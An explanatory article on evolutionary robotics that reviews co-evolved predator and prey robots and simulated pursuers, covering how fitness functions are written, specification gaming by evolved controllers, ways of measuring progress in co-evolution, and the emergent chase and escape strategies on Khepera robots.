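# Evolved predator and prey robots: unplanned strategies and the problem of writing a fitness function

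## How robots are evolved to chase and escape

Evolutionary robotics produces robots by repeated selection, copying and random mutation instead of by hand design. Researchers mostly evolve the controller, the program (usually a small neural network) that turns sensor readings into motor commands, though some also evolve the robot's body. In a predator and prey experiment, they evolve two populations at once, scoring predators on catching prey and prey on getting away, and program no tactics into either.

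*Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) traces the idea of evolving robots to Alan Turing, who suggested in the 1950s that intelligent machines might be too difficult for a person to design, and that mutation and selective reproduction could produce them instead. The first experiments in evolving autonomous robots came only in the early 1990s. Researchers soon began to study pursuit, because a chase is hard to program by hand. Differential game theory, the mathematics of such contests, gives the best strategy for simple chases. *Co-Evolution of Pursuit and Evasion I* (Miller and Cliff, 1994) points out that the theory generally gives no best strategy for realistically complex chases, and does not show how to build a strategy into a machine with limited senses and unreliable motors.

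### One generation, step by step

Much of the early work used the Khepera, a round robot 55 mm across and 70 g in weight, designed at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. It has two wheels, each with its own motor, and eight infrared sensors that respond to nearby objects, six on one side of the body and two on the other. In 1995 Mondada and Floreano, in *Evolution of neural control structures*, described three experiments that they ran entirely on the physical robot. A generation went like this:

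1. A computer holds 100 genotypes. A genotype is the string of numbers that encodes one controller, here the connection strengths and thresholds of a neural network. In the first generation the numbers are random.
2. The computer decodes one genotype into its network. Sensor readings go in, the connections strengthen or weaken them on the way, and the output values set the speed of each wheel.
3. The robot drives about under this network for a limited time. This is the trial.
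4. From measurements made during the trial the computer works out a single number, the fitness of that genotype. The rule for working it out is the fitness function. The robot then moves at random for five seconds, so that the next network does not inherit its predecessor's position, and the next trial begins.
5. After all 100 trials the computer copies the genotypes. Those with higher fitness get more copies on average, and many of the worst get none.
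6. The computer pairs the copies at random, exchanges stretches of numbers within some of the pairs (crossover) and adds small random amounts to some of the numbers (mutation). The result is 100 new genotypes, and the cycle starts again.

The connection strengths stay fixed while a robot drives, so no individual robot learns. Improvement happens only between generations, through the choice of which strings to copy.

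Details differ between experiments. In Nolfi and Floreano's *Co-evolving predator and prey robots* (1998), the best 20 of 100 individuals had five offspring each, without crossover. The prey's controller consisted of 22 eight-bit numbers, a genotype of 176 bits. Although that is tiny for a program, it allows about 10<sup>53</sup> different genotypes, and a run of 100 generations with 100 prey in each tries at most 10,000 of them. Speed is the main practical limit. One of Mondada and Floreano's runs on the real robot took about ten days. Many researchers therefore evolve their robots in simulation and transfer only the results to hardware.

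### Why the fitness function is hard to write

Mondada and Floreano's first task was about as simple as a robot task can be: drive around a small maze without hitting the walls. They began with the fitness function

Φ = V (1 − i)

where V measures the average rotation speed of the two wheels and i is the reading of whichever proximity sensor is most active, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Fast wheels raise the score and nearby walls lower it. The formula looks like a fair translation of the task. Selection under it produced robots that drove in circles, slightly smaller than the largest open space in the maze. Their wheels turned fast and they stayed clear of the walls, so they scored well, and they went nowhere. The two researchers then added a third term:

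Φ = V (1 − √Δv) (1 − i)

Here Δv is the difference between the speeds of the two wheels, which is zero when the robot drives straight. The square root increases the penalty for small differences. A difference of 0.04 lowers the score by a fifth, but without the root it would lower it by only a twenty-fifth. The researchers tried several variations before arriving at this formula, and with it the robots navigated the maze smoothly.

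Floreano and Urzelai (2000) generalise this experience in *Evolutionary Robots*, stating that designers cannot infer a fitness function from a definition of the behaviour they expect. Instead, designers start from experience, try a function out and then modify it. Part of the reason, as the circling robots show, is that a fitness function reduces a whole trial to one number, and very different behaviours can produce the same number. A designer who writes "fast and clear of walls" also wants the robot to get somewhere, but finds out that this is a separate requirement only when a robot fails to meet it.

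Floreano and Urzelai compare several ways of scoring a walking robot. A designer can reward particular rhythms in the leg controller, which strongly favours a known gait. But the designer must know in advance which rhythms make the robot walk, and the score becomes misleading if a worn part changes the effect of those rhythms. Rewarding distance covered allows more kinds of movement, so the robot may crawl instead. Rewarding the robot for running its motors while keeping its belly off the floor requires no external measuring equipment, but the robot may well move its legs without going anywhere.

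Adding more terms to the fitness function to rule out each unwanted result creates new problems. The designer has to decide how to weight and combine the terms. The search is also more likely to get stuck at a local optimum, a controller that no small change improves even though much better ones exist. And the task may become too hard for the random robots of the first generation to score any points. Floreano and Urzelai still think it is much easier to write a workable fitness function than to write the controller itself, which is the reason for using evolution.

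Another remedy is to change the robot's environment and keep the fitness function short. In their second experiment, Mondada and Floreano dropped the penalty for turning, gave the robot a simulated battery that lasted about 20 seconds, and marked out an area of the arena where it recharged. The fitness function contained no term for recharging, but a robot that ran out of power stopped collecting fitness. After 240 generations, the best robots toured the arena and returned to the charger when the battery ran low. Predator and prey experiments take this approach further. The opponent supplies most of the difficulty, so the score can simply record whether the prey was caught.

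### Welcome and unwelcome surprises

In the third Lausanne experiment, Mondada and Floreano fitted the Khepera with a gripper and scattered white balls of pressed paper, 38 mm in diameter, around the arena. Fitness was the number of balls the robot gripped during the trial. The gripping movement was a fixed routine in which the robot lowered its arm, closed the gripper, lifted the arm and let go. The network controlled the wheels and when the routine started, so evolution shaped the search and the approach.

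The best robots drove backwards, with the two-sensor side in front, until they detected something. They then turned on the spot until the sensors by the gripper faced the object, and started the grip. In the maze experiment, by contrast, the population in all three runs came to drive with the six-sensor side in front, probably because robots that did the opposite failed to notice corners in time. Mondada and Floreano explain that the sensors could not detect anything beyond the tips of the gripper, so a robot could not line itself up with a ball from a distance. Turning beside the ball solved this problem. Floreano and Urzelai later added that the infrared sensors were too coarse to tell a ball from a wall immediately, but that turning moved the object past several neighbouring sensors, whose combined readings were enough to tell them apart. The researchers proposed both explanations after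 watching the robot's behaviour.

Driving backwards to collect balls and driving in circles to avoid walls are both emergent strategies, behaviours that arise through selection and that neither the program nor the fitness function describes. Both evolved through the same procedure in the same laboratory, and both earned high scores. The designers did not expect the robot to drive backwards, but doing so served their purpose. Mondada and Floreano called the circling "a very smart behavior", but it defeated the purpose of the exercise, a result researchers now call specification gaming.

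Inspecting the scores will not reveal the distinction, because it depends on a purpose that the computer has no record of. The same behaviour can even be acceptable for one purpose and a failure for another. The gripper dropped each ball back into the arena after lifting it, so a single ball could count more than once. That did no harm in a study of grasping, but a robot meant to clear a floor could score well under the same rule without clearing anything. The rule also did not penalise wear. The first gripper could survive 10,000 to 20,000 operations, about two days of continuous evolution, and it broke down several times before the researchers had a sturdier version and some protection against robots that tried to grip the walls.

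### Two populations with coupled scores

In competitive co-evolution, each robot's score depends on robots in another population that is also evolving. Nolfi and Floreano used about the simplest scoring rule that links the two populations. If the predator touches the prey within the time limit, the predator gets 1 and the prey gets 0. Otherwise, the prey gets 1 and the predator gets 0.

Two earlier studies with simulated agents led up to such experiments. In 1991 the computer scientist John Koza evolved programs for both pursuit and evasion, but each side evolved against a fixed, optimal opponent, so, as Miller and Cliff note, the two sides did not co-evolve. In 1994 Craig Reynolds evolved tag players within a single population. They played against one another and scored higher the less time they spent as "It".

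Co-evolution eases the bootstrap problem. Suppose a researcher wants a predator that can catch a very good prey robot, and tests a first generation of random controllers against that robot. They all fail and score zero, so choosing the best 20 out of 100 amounts to picking at random, and the population drifts without improving. If the prey are evolving too, the first predators meet prey as clumsy as themselves, and varied enough that some predator is likely to catch one. Selection can then favor that predator. As the prey improve, the task gets harder at roughly the pace at which the predators become able to cope with it, and the researcher doesn't have to change the fitness function.

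The expectation that this would go on for a long time came from biology. In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), the biologists Dawkins and Krebs described how an adaptation in predators changes the selection pressure on prey, how the prey's counter-adaptation then changes the pressure on the predators, and how this can escalate into a runaway "arms race". Under their life-dinner principle, a lineage under strong selection may out-evolve one under weak selection. Rabbits are under stronger selection than foxes because a rabbit that loses the chase dies, while a fox that loses it only misses a meal. Nolfi and Floreano removed this imbalance from their experiment by letting the same share of each population reproduce.

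A fitness landscape is a map of all possible genotypes, in which the height of the ground at each point is the fitness that genotype would receive. Mutation takes small steps across the map, and selection keeps the steps that lead uphill. For a single robot in an unchanging maze, the landscape stays fixed, and a population that reaches the top of a minor hill may stay there permanently. *Co-Evolution and Ontogenetic Change in Competing Robots*, by Floreano, Nolfi and Mondada, describes how the landscape in co-evolution changes whenever the opponents change. A minor hill may then sink and force the population to move on, which was another reason for hope about co-evolution, but a good strategy may also suddenly lose its value.

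Dawkins and Krebs described four possible outcomes of an arms race. One side may drive the other to extinction. One side may reach an optimum and keep the other from reaching its own. Both may settle at a mutual local optimum, as in their example of the co-evolution of flowers and bees. Or the race may cycle endlessly. Robots cannot literally go extinct when the experimenter holds their numbers constant, so the nearest equivalent is that one side wins every trial. Under an all-or-nothing score, every loser then gets 0 and every winner gets 1, and selection stops on both sides, which is the bootstrap problem again.

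The fitness scores used for selection are not enough to show which of these outcomes has occurred. When a single population evolves in a fixed environment, rising fitness means better robots. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (Simione and Nolfi, 2019) explains that this need not be true when two populations evolve against each other. If the predators' average score rises, the predators may have improved or the prey may have got worse. If both scores stay flat for fifty generations, evolution may have stalled, or both sides may have improved at the same rate. Researchers call this last possibility the Red Queen effect, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. The biologist Leigh Van Valen introduced the comparison to evolutionary theory in 1973. To measure progress,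 researchers have to match the best robots of one generation against opponents from other generations, in extra trials that don't affect which robots reproduce.

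## Simulated pursuers and evaders whose eyes and bodies evolve

Miller and Cliff wrote their 1994 review as groundwork for their own simulations at the University of Sussex. They wanted to know whether co-evolving simulated robots would develop increasingly complex tactics, and how those tactics would depend on the relative speed of the two sides. They also planned to put randomly active units into some controllers to see whether evaders would evolve unpredictable ways of escaping. They published the results in 1995 and 1996 as Cliff and Miller.

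In simulation, the robots' bodies could evolve as well. The position of an eye can be another number in the genotype, whereas a Khepera's sensors stay where its designers put them.

### Unpredictable escape in animals

The idea of adding random units came from biology. Miller and Cliff describe pursuit as fairly simple, with an animal heading for where it sees its target, remembers seeing it or expects it to be. Escape generally has three phases. While the predator is some way off, the prey runs directly away. If the predator starts to catch up, the prey zigzags erratically. If the predator seizes it, the prey may go into sudden convulsions, sometimes alternating with playing dead. Biologists call the zigzags and convulsions protean behaviour, after Proteus, the Greek sea god who kept changing shape to avoid capture. The term covers any behaviour that helps an animal because its opponent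 cannot predict it.

A rabbit that always took the shortest escape route would be easy prey for a fox that had learned to expect this. Suppose the rabbit can dodge left or right, and the fox catches it by guessing the direction correctly. If the rabbit goes left with probability p, a fox that knows p will guess the more likely side and succeed with probability equal to the larger of p and 1 − p. The rabbit does best at p = ½, where the fox succeeds only half the time. Game theorists call choosing at random with set probabilities a mixed strategy, and they have proved mixed strategies optimal in many pursuit games.

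Some of the evidence comes from moths. Many species respond to a bat's ultrasound with dives, loops and tight turns in no known order, while some species, presumably from places without bats, cannot do this. In 1961 the biologists Roeder and Treat compared the two kinds and found that the moths that made these evasive moves had on average a 40% higher escape rate per encounter. The two kinds may also differ in other ways, but an effect this large is hard to dismiss.

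Protean behaviour can also look like a malfunction. Laboratory rats sometimes go into convulsions when a technician jangles keys. The British researcher Michael Chance, who began the study of protean behaviour in the 1950s, found that rats with somewhere to hide ran there instead. The convulsions were therefore a defence the rats used when they had no better one. Miller and Cliff thought biologists had long overlooked such behaviour because they expected adaptations to look orderly.

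Later experiments have made the benefit of unpredictability look less certain. Jones and colleagues had people hunt moving prey on a computer, and found individual prey harder to catch when their turning angles varied randomly over a wide range rather than a narrow one. But a wide range also means sharper turns, so unpredictability may not be the whole explanation. The University of Bristol's *Scientists use robots to reveal how predatory fish cope with unpredictable prey* (2022) describes a test of real fish chasing robotic prey. Fish that faced unpredictable prey could not adjust their approach speed to suit the coming escape angle, but they did just as well overall as fish that faced predictable prey, because they accelerated more later in the pursuit.

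Unpredictability helps only against an opponent that relies on prediction and cannot compensate in other ways when prediction fails. Whether a simulated evader faces such an opponent depends on which pursuers have evolved so far. Cliff and Miller's scoring rules gave no credit for erratic movement, so zigzagging could spread only if it kept evaders alive.

### The simulated chase

Cliff and Miller's pursuer and evader moved about an otherwise empty two-dimensional world, with no walls to hide behind or corners to get trapped in. Both had momentum, so neither could stop or turn instantly, and the evader could gain ground by turning when the pursuer was moving too fast to follow.

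Each genotype was about 1,600 bits long and specified both the agent's eyes and its neural network. This allows more than 10<sup>481</sup> genotypes, compared with 10<sup>53</sup> for the prey in Nolfi and Floreano's experiment. The networks were recurrent, with some connections leading back to earlier units, so a unit's activity depended on what had just happened as well as on what the eyes were currently detecting. A controller needs some memory of this kind to detect which way an opponent is moving.

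The pursuers and evaders formed two populations of 100 each. In each generation, every individual met the best opponent of the previous generation. This required only 200 pairings, compared with 10,000 to match every pursuer with every evader. All the members of a population faced the same opponent, so their scores were comparable within that generation. But selection favoured whatever worked against that particular opponent, including traits that exploited any peculiar weakness it had.

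A trial lasted at most 15 seconds of simulated time, and each agent had a limited supply of energy. The evader's score was the time it survived:

F<sub>evader</sub> = time until contact, or the full 15 seconds if there was none

The pursuer's score was the rate at which it approached the evader, summed over the trial, with a bonus for contact:

F<sub>pursuer</sub> = Σ (rate of approach × length of time step) + bonus if contact occurs

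The rate of approach is how fast the gap between pursuer and evader is closing. If a widening gap counts as negative approach, most of the terms in the sum cancel, leaving the starting distance minus the final distance. A pursuer that starts 10 units away and finishes 3 units away then scores 7, however it moved in between.

A score of this kind eases the bootstrap problem, because a pursuer that drifts roughly towards the evader scores higher than one that spins on the spot, even if neither makes contact. But the designer now rewards a particular means of catching prey. A pursuer that lies in wait earns nothing for waiting, and neither does one that makes a detour to cut the evader off, at least until the gap begins to close. (Later researchers compared time and distance as scores for predators directly.)

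The two rules also meant that the contest was not zero-sum, since one side's gain was not always the other's loss. A pursuer could close most of the gap and follow just behind the evader until time ran out. It would earn nearly all the available credit for approach, while the evader would get the maximum score for surviving, because the evader's rule ignored distance and scored a narrow escape the same as a wide one. The two populations could in principle settle into this kind of chase, with only the contact bonus pushing the pursuers out of it.

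### How to see progress when the scores do not show it

Cliff and Miller followed one of their runs for 700 generations. The raw scores were a poor guide to what was happening, because the opponents were changing too.

The scoring rules made the curves even harder to read. When every trial has one winner and one loser, the two populations' average scores always add up to the same total, so one rises only when the other falls. Scores for survival time and approach have no such fixed relation, so both curves may rise or fall together, and neither can be used to check the other.

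After the run, Cliff and Miller therefore took the best individual of each generation and matched it against the best opponent of every earlier generation. They plotted the scores as a grid of shaded cells, which they named a CIAO plot, for "current individual versus ancestral opponent". One axis shows the generation of the individual, the other shows the generation of its opponent, and the shade shows the score.

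The following invented example shows how to read such a grid. The numbers are evaders' survival times in seconds.

| Evader from generation | Pursuer from 100 | Pursuer from 300 | Pursuer from 500 | Pursuer from 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | | | |
| 300 | 10 | 6 | | |
| 500 | 13 | 10 | 6 | |
| 700 | 15 | 13 | 10 | 6 |

Along the diagonal, where each evader meets a pursuer of its own time, the score is always 6 seconds. The first column shows the evaders improving steadily against the same early pursuer, from 6 seconds to 15. Since later evaders still survive only 6 seconds against their contemporaries, the pursuers must have improved as well. Because of this Red Queen effect, an experimenter who plotted only the diagonal would see a flat line and might conclude that evolution had stalled.

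If the populations kept returning to old strategies, the grid would show alternating light and dark bands instead of a gradual change of shade. For example, the evaders of generation 500 might do well against pursuers from generation 300 but badly against those from generation 100, whose tactics they could no longer counter.

In the 700-generation run, contests with ancestral opponents showed progress that the raw scores did not. Cliff and Miller also compared the genotypes of different generations to measure how much a population had changed genetically. This measure cannot replace the contests, because random drift can change a population's genotypes a great deal without making it any better at pursuit or evasion.

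The method depends heavily on simulation. A complete grid for 700 generations, which includes both sides' contests with their ancestors, has 490,000 cells. With one trial of up to 15 seconds per cell, physical robots would need up to 85 days to run them all in real time. Researchers can reduce the number of trials by testing only every tenth or fiftieth generation, but they may then miss short cycles.

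A more serious limit of CIAO plots is that they measure only historical progress, which is improvement against past opponents from the same run. They can't prove global progress, which is improvement against all possible opponents. The evaders of generation 700 might beat every pursuer in their own history and still lose to a mediocre one from another run. Cliff and Miller's results gave good reason to take this possibility seriously. Co-evolution produced capable pursuers and evaders from random beginnings, but both were rather specialized to their current opponents' behavior. The testing procedure encouraged this because an individual gained nothing from being able to deal with any opponent except the latest champion.

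### Where the eyes ended up

The best-known result of these simulations is that pursuers usually evolved eyes on the front, while evaders usually evolved eyes that pointed sideways or even backwards. Cheetahs and gazelles show a similar difference. Eyes were not part of either scoring rule, and Cliff and Miller did not build in any difference between the two populations that would have put their eyes in different places. The eye positions are therefore emergent in the same sense that a strategy can be.

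A pursuer heading for its target has the target in front of it, and small differences between what its left and right eyes detect are enough to steer by. An evader running away has the pursuer behind it, where forward-facing eyes would be useless. Because each eye position suits a particular way of moving, the two have to evolve together. For example, a mutation that moves an evader's eyes to the back does not help if its network still turns it towards whatever it sees.

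Cliff and Miller found that several features of their set-up promoted the co-evolution of eyes and networks. They spread each population out in space, so different variants could persist in different places. They allowed gene duplication, in which a stretch of the genotype is copied and the copy can change while the original still works. The fixed program that built an agent from its genotype also allowed bilateral symmetry, so one set of instructions could produce a matching pair of eyes with matching connections. Without symmetry, evolution would have to find the left and right halves of a good steering mechanism separately. These choices made forward-looking pursuers much easier for evolution to find, although none of them required pursuers to look forward.

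A single simulated world with its own peculiar physics is a narrow basis for a general claim about eyes and pursuit. Support came from a group at the University of Skövde in Sweden, who used a different simulation, modelled on the Khepera. (Other researchers have since evolved predators' vision against prey that herd together.)

### Making the robots pay for better bodies

In *Co-evolving Task-Dependent Visual Morphologies in Predator-Prey Experiments*, Buason and Ziemke (2003) used Nolfi and Floreano's predator and prey scenario, but evolved the view angle and range of the robot's camera along with its neural network. In related experiments, the group also let the camera's direction evolve. They ran a long series of experiments, each leaving more of the design to evolution than the last, to reduce the human designer's influence.

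Predators evolved a relatively narrow, long-range view, while prey evolved a wider view with a shorter range. This agrees well with Cliff and Miller's result, although different quantities could evolve in the two studies. A predator has to find its prey from a distance and then keep it ahead. Prey can ignore a predator on the far side of the arena, but a nearby one may come from any direction.

The prey did not evolve a wide view and a long range together because Buason and Ziemke introduced constraints and made some of the parameters depend on one another. In some conditions, an advantage in one respect therefore brought a disadvantage in another, and speed was one of the traits traded off. If a better camera had no drawback, selection would not keep its view or range small, although a feature that made no difference to the score could drift at random.

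A small calculation shows what such a price does. Suppose a prey robot escapes if it notices the predator in time and then outruns it. Let a be the share of the full circle that its camera covers, and suppose that this is also the probability of noticing the predator. Let the probability of outrunning it equal the prey's top speed s, on a scale from 0 to 1. The designer decides that a wider view makes the robot slower, according to

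s = 1 − ka

where k is the price of vision. The probability of escape is then

E = a(1 − ka)

When k is ½ or less, E is highest at a = 1, an all-round view. When k is above ½, E is highest at a = 1/(2k). The prey's fitness function is the probability of escaping in every row of the following table.

| Price of vision, k | Best view angle | Top speed | Probability of escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 360° | 1 | 1 |
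| 0.25 | 360° | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 180° | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 90° | 0.5 | 0.125 |

If a wider view carries no speed penalty, the prey can see all round and keep its full speed. A small penalty slows it down but leaves the best body unchanged, because all-round vision is still worth the lost speed. At a penalty of 1, the best body has only half the view, and the prey needs different behaviour too. For example, it might have to keep turning to cover its blind side. At a penalty of 2, the best body sees only a quarter of the circle, and a strategy of watching for the predator is no longer of much use.

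The real experiments are more complicated, since the predators change too and the network has to evolve to suit the camera. But the calculation shows why a penalty is as much a part of the task's specification as the fitness function is. The fitness function is "escape from the predator" in all four rows, so a designer who reads only that cannot predict which prey will evolve. The calculation also suggests some caution about the evolved predators' narrow view, because how narrow it became depends partly on how heavily the designers penalized width. However, a penalty that is the same for both species cannot by itself explain why predators and prey came to differ, and that difference is the better-supported finding.

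With a fixed number of input neurons, a wider view is less precise, and this trade-off affects evolution even when the designer sets no penalty for a wide view. In Nolfi and Floreano's original robots, the predator's camera covered 36 degrees and fed five input neurons, so each neuron covered about 7 degrees. If the same five neurons had to cover 240 degrees, each would cover 48 degrees, and the robot could locate its opponent only roughly.

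Cliff and Miller's simulations also had limits of this sort. Trials ended after 15 seconds, so an evader that used up all its energy in exactly that time could get a perfect score, though it would be helpless afterward. A designer who wanted an evader with stamina would have to lengthen the trial or change the energy supply, but could leave the scoring rule unchanged. Pursuers had limited energy too, and a long chase at full speed might use it up before they caught the evader.

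Penalizing complexity may also improve robots by the designer's own standard. In experiments on other tasks, Nagar and colleagues penalized complexity and found that comparatively simple bodies and controllers evolved even as the environment became more complex. These simple robots performed better overall than the more complex ones that evolved without the penalty. One plausible reason is that evolution has fewer parameters to tune in a simple robot.

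In their last set of experiments, the Skövde group let the robots alter their environment, whereas earlier robots could only adapt to it. This removed another of the designers' decisions but created new ones, since the designers had to choose which parts of the environment a robot could change and by how much. If reshaping the arena carried no penalty, a prey robot might not need to outrun the predator.

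## Khepera robots: the strategies that appeared

Cliff and Miller's pursuers and evaders existed only in simulation. Between 1997 and 1999, Dario Floreano, Stefano Nolfi and Francesco Mondada evolved predators and prey for Khepera robots. They ran most of the experiments in a simulation based on measurements of the robots, and the rest on the robots themselves. Because they worked with real machines, their scoring rule could use only what the robots' hardware could register.

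### The arena, the robots and the score

The robots met in a square arena, 47 cm on each side, with high white walls. Both had the Khepera's usual eight infrared sensors, with none on the left and right sides of the body because the wheels and motors left no room there. The predator also had a camera, a single row of 64 light-sensitive elements that covered 36 degrees. The prey had no camera, and it carried a black projection that stood out against the white walls, so a predator facing it could detect it anywhere in the arena. In return, the prey could drive twice as fast as the predator. Nolfi and Floreano give their top speeds as 160 and 80 mm per second.

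An infrared sensor emits light and measures how much comes back, and a small round robot reflects much less than a large white wall. Floreano and colleagues put the detection range at about 3 cm for a wall and 1 cm for another robot, even with white paper wrapped around the robots' bases to make them reflect more. The physical robots read their sensors and adjusted their wheels about 15 times a second. At its full speed of 160 mm per second, a prey robot covered 1.1 cm between readings, slightly more than the distance at which it could detect a predator, so it could run into a stationary predator without detecting it. It had time for two or three readings when approaching a wall.

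Each robot's controller was a tiny neural network in which sensor signals went straight to two motor neurons, one for each wheel. Each motor neuron also received both neurons' previous outputs, and these feedback connections were the network's only memory. The predator's network had 30 connections and the prey's had 20, and each network had two thresholds. Each connection and threshold took five bits, so the genotypes were 160 bits long for the predator and 110 for the prey, at most a tenth as long as Cliff and Miller's.

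A trial ended when the predator touched the prey, or after 500 steps if it never did. One step is one cycle of reading the sensors and setting the wheel speeds. If t is the number of steps before contact, or 500 if there was none, then

F<sub>prey</sub> = average of t/500 over all trials

F<sub>predator</sub> = average of (1 − t/500) over all trials

Suppose a prey robot meets three predators. The first catches it after 100 steps, the second after 400, and the third never does. The prey scores (0.2 + 0.8 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. A predator with the same three results would score 0.33.

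This rule distinguishes a quick catch from a slow one, unlike the all-or-nothing rule in Nolfi and Floreano's 1998 paper. It has no term for distance, which the robots could not measure, and none for hitting walls. Each robot had a metal ring that registered contact with the other robot but not with a wall, so a predator that hit a wall lost only time.

Each robot faced the best opponents of several recent generations, ten in the simulated runs and five on the physical robots.

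### Simulated and physical runs

In the physical experiment, each robot received power and a data link through a cable hung from a rotating bar. In earlier experiments, a workstation had run the neural network and steered the robot through the cable. With two robots this caused delays that disturbed the chase, so the team moved the networks onto the robots' own processors and kept selection and mutation on the workstation. At the end of each trial, the prey's processor reported the number of steps, and both robots then moved randomly for five seconds to separate. With 20 individuals on each side, 25 generations took about 40 hours.

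A simulated run had 100 predators and 100 prey and lasted 100 generations. Each individual faced ten opponents in each generation, for a total of 200,000 trials. On physical robots, these trials could take three months, with up to 35 seconds for each chase and five for separating the robots. Floreano and Nolfi's *Adaptive Behavior in Competing Co-Evolving Species* reports that a simulated run took 8 to 10 hours on a workstation of the time.

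To make the simulation realistic, the researchers placed a real robot at 20 distances from a wall, 2 mm apart, and recorded all its sensors at 180 orientations for each distance. They repeated the measurements with another robot in place of the wall. The simulator took its sensor readings from tables of these measurements, so it reproduced the sensors' weak response to other robots and the gaps at the sides.

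Published accounts of these experiments disagree on some of the numbers:

| | Individuals on each side, simulated runs | Longest trial | Detection range of the infrared sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floreano and colleagues | 100 | 500 steps, about 35 seconds on the physical robots | about 3 cm for a wall, 1 cm for a robot |
| Nolfi and Floreano | 100 | 500 steps, up to 50 seconds | 3–4 cm at most |
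| Floreano and Keller | 80 | 2 minutes | less than 0.5 cm for a predator |

Floreano and Keller also report ten simulated and three physical runs, while Floreano and Nolfi describe six simulated runs for each type of controller. Some of these differences may reflect different series of experiments. The reported range of the predator's camera varies from 70 cm in Nolfi and Floreano's *Learning and Evolution* (1999) to 100 cm in Floreano and Keller's article, but this doesn't matter in practice because the arena is only 66 cm from corner to corner. In every account, the predator can detect the prey from across the arena, while the prey can detect the predator only at the last moment.

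### One simulated run in six stages

Floreano and Keller illustrate the results with a single simulated run, divided into six stages. Floreano's earlier paper, *Reducing Human Design and Increasing Adaptability in Evolutionary Robotics*, describes a simulated run in six similar stages and dates some of them by generation. The two accounts mostly agree, and the earlier one adds some detail.

In the first generations, most predators and prey turned on the spot without any coordination. Hardly any predator could reach the prey, so the prey scored well whatever they did, and selection had little effect on them. But any predator that happened to drive into a prey robot gained a clear advantage.

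**Fast flight and interception.** Within a few generations, the prey were driving fast around the arena. They were twice as fast as the predators, which could not catch them in a straight chase and evolved to track the prey with the camera and cut across its path. Floreano describes predators that stayed near the centre and attacked only when the prey came close.

A predator without a distance sensor of sufficient range needs another way to tell when the prey is close. Floreano and colleagues analysed the evolved networks and concluded that the predators used the speed at which the prey moved across the camera image, a method nobody had designed into the networks. A prey robot crossing at 160 mm per second moves through the view at about 23 degrees per second when it is 40 cm away and about 92 degrees per second when it is 10 cm away. It passes from one of the predator's five camera inputs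 to the next in about 0.3 seconds at the longer distance and 0.08 seconds at the shorter one.

The predators then became so good at catching prey that they lost the ability to detect and avoid walls. Floreano and Keller attribute this to weak selection. A predator that nearly always makes contact before it reaches a wall scores the same whether or not it can avoid one, so mutations that damage this ability spread unchecked. Floreano's earlier account dates the drop in the predators' performance to about generation 65 and describes the fault slightly differently, as a temporary inability to tell walls from prey. For example, a predator heads for the prey, misses it and crashes into the wall. Either fault would not lower the predators' scores as long as they kept hitting the prey.

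**Prey that wait and back away.** The next prey to succeed stayed more or less in one place, let the predator approach and reversed away from it. Floreano dates a good example to about generation 75. Waiting worked because the sensors had a short range. When predator and prey drive straight at each other at full speed, they close the last centimetre in about 0.04 seconds, less than the time between two sensor readings. If the prey stands still, the predator takes 0.125 seconds, so the prey has time to detect it and respond. The prey then escapes because it is faster.

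This strategy was weak because the prey's sensors left a gap on either side of its body. Some predators that missed kept driving in a small circle and attacking again until they happened to approach from a side where the prey could not detect them.

The prey went back to driving at top speed, this time along the walls. In response, the predators evolved what the researchers called a "spider" strategy. The predator backed slowly until it reached a wall and waited there for the prey. The prey's sensors picked up a strong reflection from the white wall but only a weak one from the predator in front of it, so the prey detected the predator too late to turn away.

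The predator lost little by waiting. A lap of the arena along the walls is less than 188 cm, so a prey robot moving at 160 mm per second completes it in under 12 seconds. In a 50-second trial, a predator already in position would therefore lose at most about a quarter of the available score before the prey ran into it. Chasing prey that moved twice as fast as the predator would usually take longer.

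The spider strategy only works against prey that keep moving. If the prey also stays put, neither robot approaches the other, the time runs out and the prey gets the full score. Floreano and Nolfi found this weakness in extra trials with opponents from other generations. In the run they describe, the spider strategy appeared around generation 90. The best predators from that time scored fairly well against recent prey but could hardly catch the best prey of generations 0–10, 35–50 and 70–80.

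**Prey that spin in place.** In the last stage, the prey spun quickly in place. It had lost many earlier trials because of gaps in its senses, and spinning kept either blind side from facing the same way for long, so a predator was less likely to arrive unnoticed. When the prey detected a predator, it reversed away, keeping its six front sensors pointed at the predator. In Floreano's account, which places this stage at generation 99, the prey then approached the predator again from outside the narrow view of the predator's camera, without touching it, and circled while the predator turned to find it.

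All of these strategies were emergent. In *Evolution of Embodied Intelligence*, Floreano, Mondada and colleagues call the results "quite surprising" and describe predators that followed the prey at generation 20, intercepted it at generation 45 and waited at the wall at generation 70. The timing evidently varied. The researchers never saw either side win permanently, even when they extended a run to 500 generations. Old strategies also returned when the opponents that had defeated them were gone.

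Observers who knew the robots' sensors watched the trials and explained why each strategy worked. Their explanations fit the behaviour well, but the researchers did not test each one separately, for example by making the predator as reflective as the wall and checking whether the spider strategy disappeared. The predator's weak reflection is still a convincing explanation for the spider strategy, because the researchers had measured it before building the simulation.

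### The prey that benefited from dim light

During exploratory experiments, the researchers found that the predator's camera, which adjusted itself to the lighting, took longer to produce a reliable image in dim light. The predator then updated its view of the prey less often, and Floreano and colleagues report that the prey exploited this.

The prey's network received only infrared proximity readings, so a prey robot could not dim the light or detect that the camera had slowed down. Selection could still favour ways of moving that a slow camera failed to follow, without any robot detecting the slowdown. The researchers had taken no special care to shield the arena from changes in daylight, and a 40-hour run includes at least one night.

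The researchers responded by attaching a 20-watt halogen lamp to the bar above the arena, after which the camera image refreshed about 15 times a second. They left the fitness function unchanged. The score was correct by its own definition, since prey that escaped because of a slow camera had still escaped, but the researchers objected that the contest had come to depend on the lighting in the room.

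The researchers presented the spider strategy as one of their most interesting results, although it also depended on a weakness in the opponent's sensors. They had tried to reduce that weakness too, with white paper around the robots' bases. They accepted what remained of it as a feature of the two robots, but treated the camera's slowness in poor light as a fault in the set-up.

### What evolved on the physical robots

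In the physical run, the scores of predators and prey converged quickly, then moved apart after generation 15. The best prey of generation 13 drove quickly around the arena, while the predator turned in place and attacked only when the prey was within a certain distance. By generation 20, the prey was spinning in place and dodging at the last moment, and the predator circled back after each miss until it caught the prey from the side. At generation 22, the prey was following the walls at high speed again. The predator had lost the ability to avoid walls, which it had not needed for several generations, and crashed into them when it missed the prey.

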